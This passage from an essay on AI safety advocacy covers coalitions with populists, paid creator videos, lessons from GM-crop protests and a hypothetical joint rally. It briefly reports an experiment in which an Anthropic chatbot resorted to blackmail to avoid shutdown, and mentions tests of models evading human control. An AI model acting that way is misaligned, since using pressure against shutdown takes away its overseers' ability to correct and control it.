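The Future of Life Institute tried something broader in January 2026, when it invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, among them church leaders, trade unionists, progressives and Trump supporters. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories have included Bannon, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the invitations were so secret that nobody knew who else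 was coming until they walked in. Secrecy may have made it easier for rivals to attend, but it was an unfortunate way to start a campaign against concentrated power, which the declaration opposes.

Some people think any coalition must involve discomfort. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, cites Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. His example also shows the risk of such alliances. In 2021, while Navalny was in a Russian prison, Amnesty International stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience for about ten weeks because of nationalist remarks he had made more than a decade earlier.

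Who leads a coalition may matter more than who joins it. In the golf-club experiment by Nelson and colleagues, students turned against a proposal when they read that extremists were leading the campaign for it. Humans First led the May letter. To reduce the risk of a similar reaction, advocates could publish the next one themselves and invite Kremer to sign.

### Paying video creators

ControlAI, a British non-profit, tries to reach the public without any political ally by paying people with large online audiences to make videos about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says there is a "massive awareness gap" and that much of the public now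 gets its information from creators.

View counts do not measure how many people believe a video, just as the number of programmes RT made about 5G did not measure how many people believed them. Creators can also reach communities that distrust officials, or that AI researchers rarely talk to. Janet Oganah, who makes videos about AI and work, has many viewers in Africa and the African diaspora.

Online audiences reward alarm, however. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it drew 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in the research paper, but a viewer could easily get the wrong idea of what had happened. Sponsors who want to protect their credibility could insist on approving titles as well as scripts.

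Paid messages again raise the question of astroturfing, although a creator's independence can reduce suspicion. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a video sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who knows this has less reason to suspect that ControlAI bought his opinion.

### What AI safety writers learned from earlier protests

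Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, looked for lessons in older campaigns. For his main study, he spent 70 to 80 hours on the European movement against GM crops and surveyed six historians. In *Go Mobilize* (2023), he attributes the movement's success partly to sympathetic politicians in government and to countries' power to make their own rules. The movement also brought together farmers, consumers and religious groups, and it gained from shocks such as mad cow disease that had no logical connection to GM food.

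Harrison found that the protesters talked about injustice more than risk. He advised AI campaigners to do the same, and to blame particular companies rather than an impersonal AI race. This is probably good advice for attracting supporters, but accusations against particular companies are also easier to turn into conspiracy theories. Campaigners can lower that risk by criticising what companies have publicly done and not speculating about secret intentions.

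He recommended allying with artists, who object to companies training AI on their work. He was more doubtful about groups that campaign against biased algorithms, because they distrusted the idea of extinction risk, which one of them had called "corporate-funded junk science".

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, also estimated that protests made Europe's halt to new GM crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, and Germany's exit from nuclear power 10 to 30 points more likely. These are informed guesses, since he spent only two to four hours on most of the cases he studied. He concluded that experts working inside government had benefited from protests outside it, which is evidence that advocates don't have to choose between Leicht's approach and a mass movement.

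One of his cases is relevant to the accusation that China is behind opposition to data centres. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan suggested that the Soviet Union was manipulating Americans who wanted to freeze the number of nuclear weapons. Supporters of the freeze collected several million signatures and won referendums in nine states, and Reagan later said he was on their side.

Readers objected that the campaign against GM crops had been a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too strictly, but said he was studying whether protest works, not whether the protesters were right. The distinction matters because Germany's anti-nuclear movement also won, and its success probably increased deaths from air pollution. If AI safety advocates were mistaken, the same methods would work for them too.

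Parts of his analysis are out of date. In 2023 he thought AI companies spent less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had, and he estimated that the biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies and investors before the 2026 elections alone, though some of that money supports regulation. He also thought the main obstacle to a pause was a lack of political allies. Advocates of regulation now have allies from Hawley to Sanders, although few of them have called for a pause.

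### A joint rally

Suppose a small AI safety group wants its state to require independent testing of the most powerful models. It can bring 50 people to the state capitol. A well-known activist offers to bring 500 more to a joint rally, but she also tells her followers that data centres are part of a scheme to inject everyone with vaccines. The group could refuse, accept on written terms, or accept without conditions.

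| Choice | Credibility | Reach | Control of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Safest, though opponents may link the two anyway | The group's own supporters | Full |
| Join on written terms | Some risk | Many of her followers, if she agrees | Good on stage, poor in the crowd |
| Join without terms | Greatest risk | Largest crowd, though some allies may stay away | Very little |

First, the group should find out whom it is dealing with. In Kenilworth, one of the organisers learned about Kremer's record only on the day of the protest, when it was too late to decide anything.

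The group could propose written terms under which everyone on stage commits to the single demand for testing, each side may criticise the other in public, and the group may withdraw if a speaker brings up vaccines. It would publish the terms before the rally, along with a statement that it considers the vaccine story false. If the activist refuses, the group has learned that she wants to use its name for something other than testing.

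Even with good terms, no one can control what 500 people put on their placards, and a rally of 550 would do the bill little good if the evening news coverage was about vaccines. With a joint letter, the advocates would lose the crowd but keep control of the message. If the activist will sign one, a letter is probably the better choice.

For a group that mainly campaigns, agreeing written terms with conspiratorial allies seems a reasonable compromise. A research organisation should usually refuse to join them, because officials listen to it for its judgement and more supporters add little to that. Joining without terms is hard to justify for either kind of organisation. These recommendations rest mostly on judgement. The radical flank experiments support keeping advocates visibly distinct from such allies, but nobody has tested whether a written agreement is enough to keep them distinct.

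### Habits that help with any ally

Advocates should say who pays them. Merck's payments in Texas, Monsanto's ghostwriting and Peter Daszak's undeclared interests all did more damage because they came out later. Results from Barnes and colleagues suggest that admitting a financial interest also does some damage, but Barnes and colleagues did not compare interests that scientists declared with interests that somebody else exposed.

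Advocates of regulation have not always met this standard. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, notes that Anthropic has disclosed giving $20 million to Public First Action, whose other donors are not public. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement that effective altruists had launched, and that summer she still would not say how much Humans First had borrowed from the Center for AI Safety. Publishing the loan agreement on the first day would have left reporters with less to discover, though it would not have satisfied every critic.

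Correcting an ally's false claims is harder, because it may end the alliance. The evidence for doing it is indirect. Green and colleagues found that scientists who alleged a cover-up lost a great deal of credibility, so an advocate has good reason not to appear to agree with someone who makes such a claim. It is unknown whether a public correction prevents the damage. A prompt, short correction in the advocate's own words seems wiser than silence or a long quarrel that gives the false claim more publicity.

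Advocates could also say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who wants to slow AI development might name the tests a model would have to pass before they would support going faster, such as independent teams repeatedly failing to make it evade human control. This would help distinguish a forecast from a belief that no evidence could change, and it would hold advocates to account if developers met the conditions. No experiment shows that it would win over the public, so the main reason to do it is honesty.

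The last habit is to answer suspicious people's questions properly. A resident who asks whether a data centre is part of a vaccine plot may also want to know who owns it, how much water it will use and why the council signed a confidentiality agreement. An advocate can say that there is no evidence of a plot, then answer the other questions or help the resident demand the documents. The FCC lost in court because it had not given its reasons, and Kahan warned about emphatic assurances. Neither example involved AI, but both are reasons to give people an explanation they can check.
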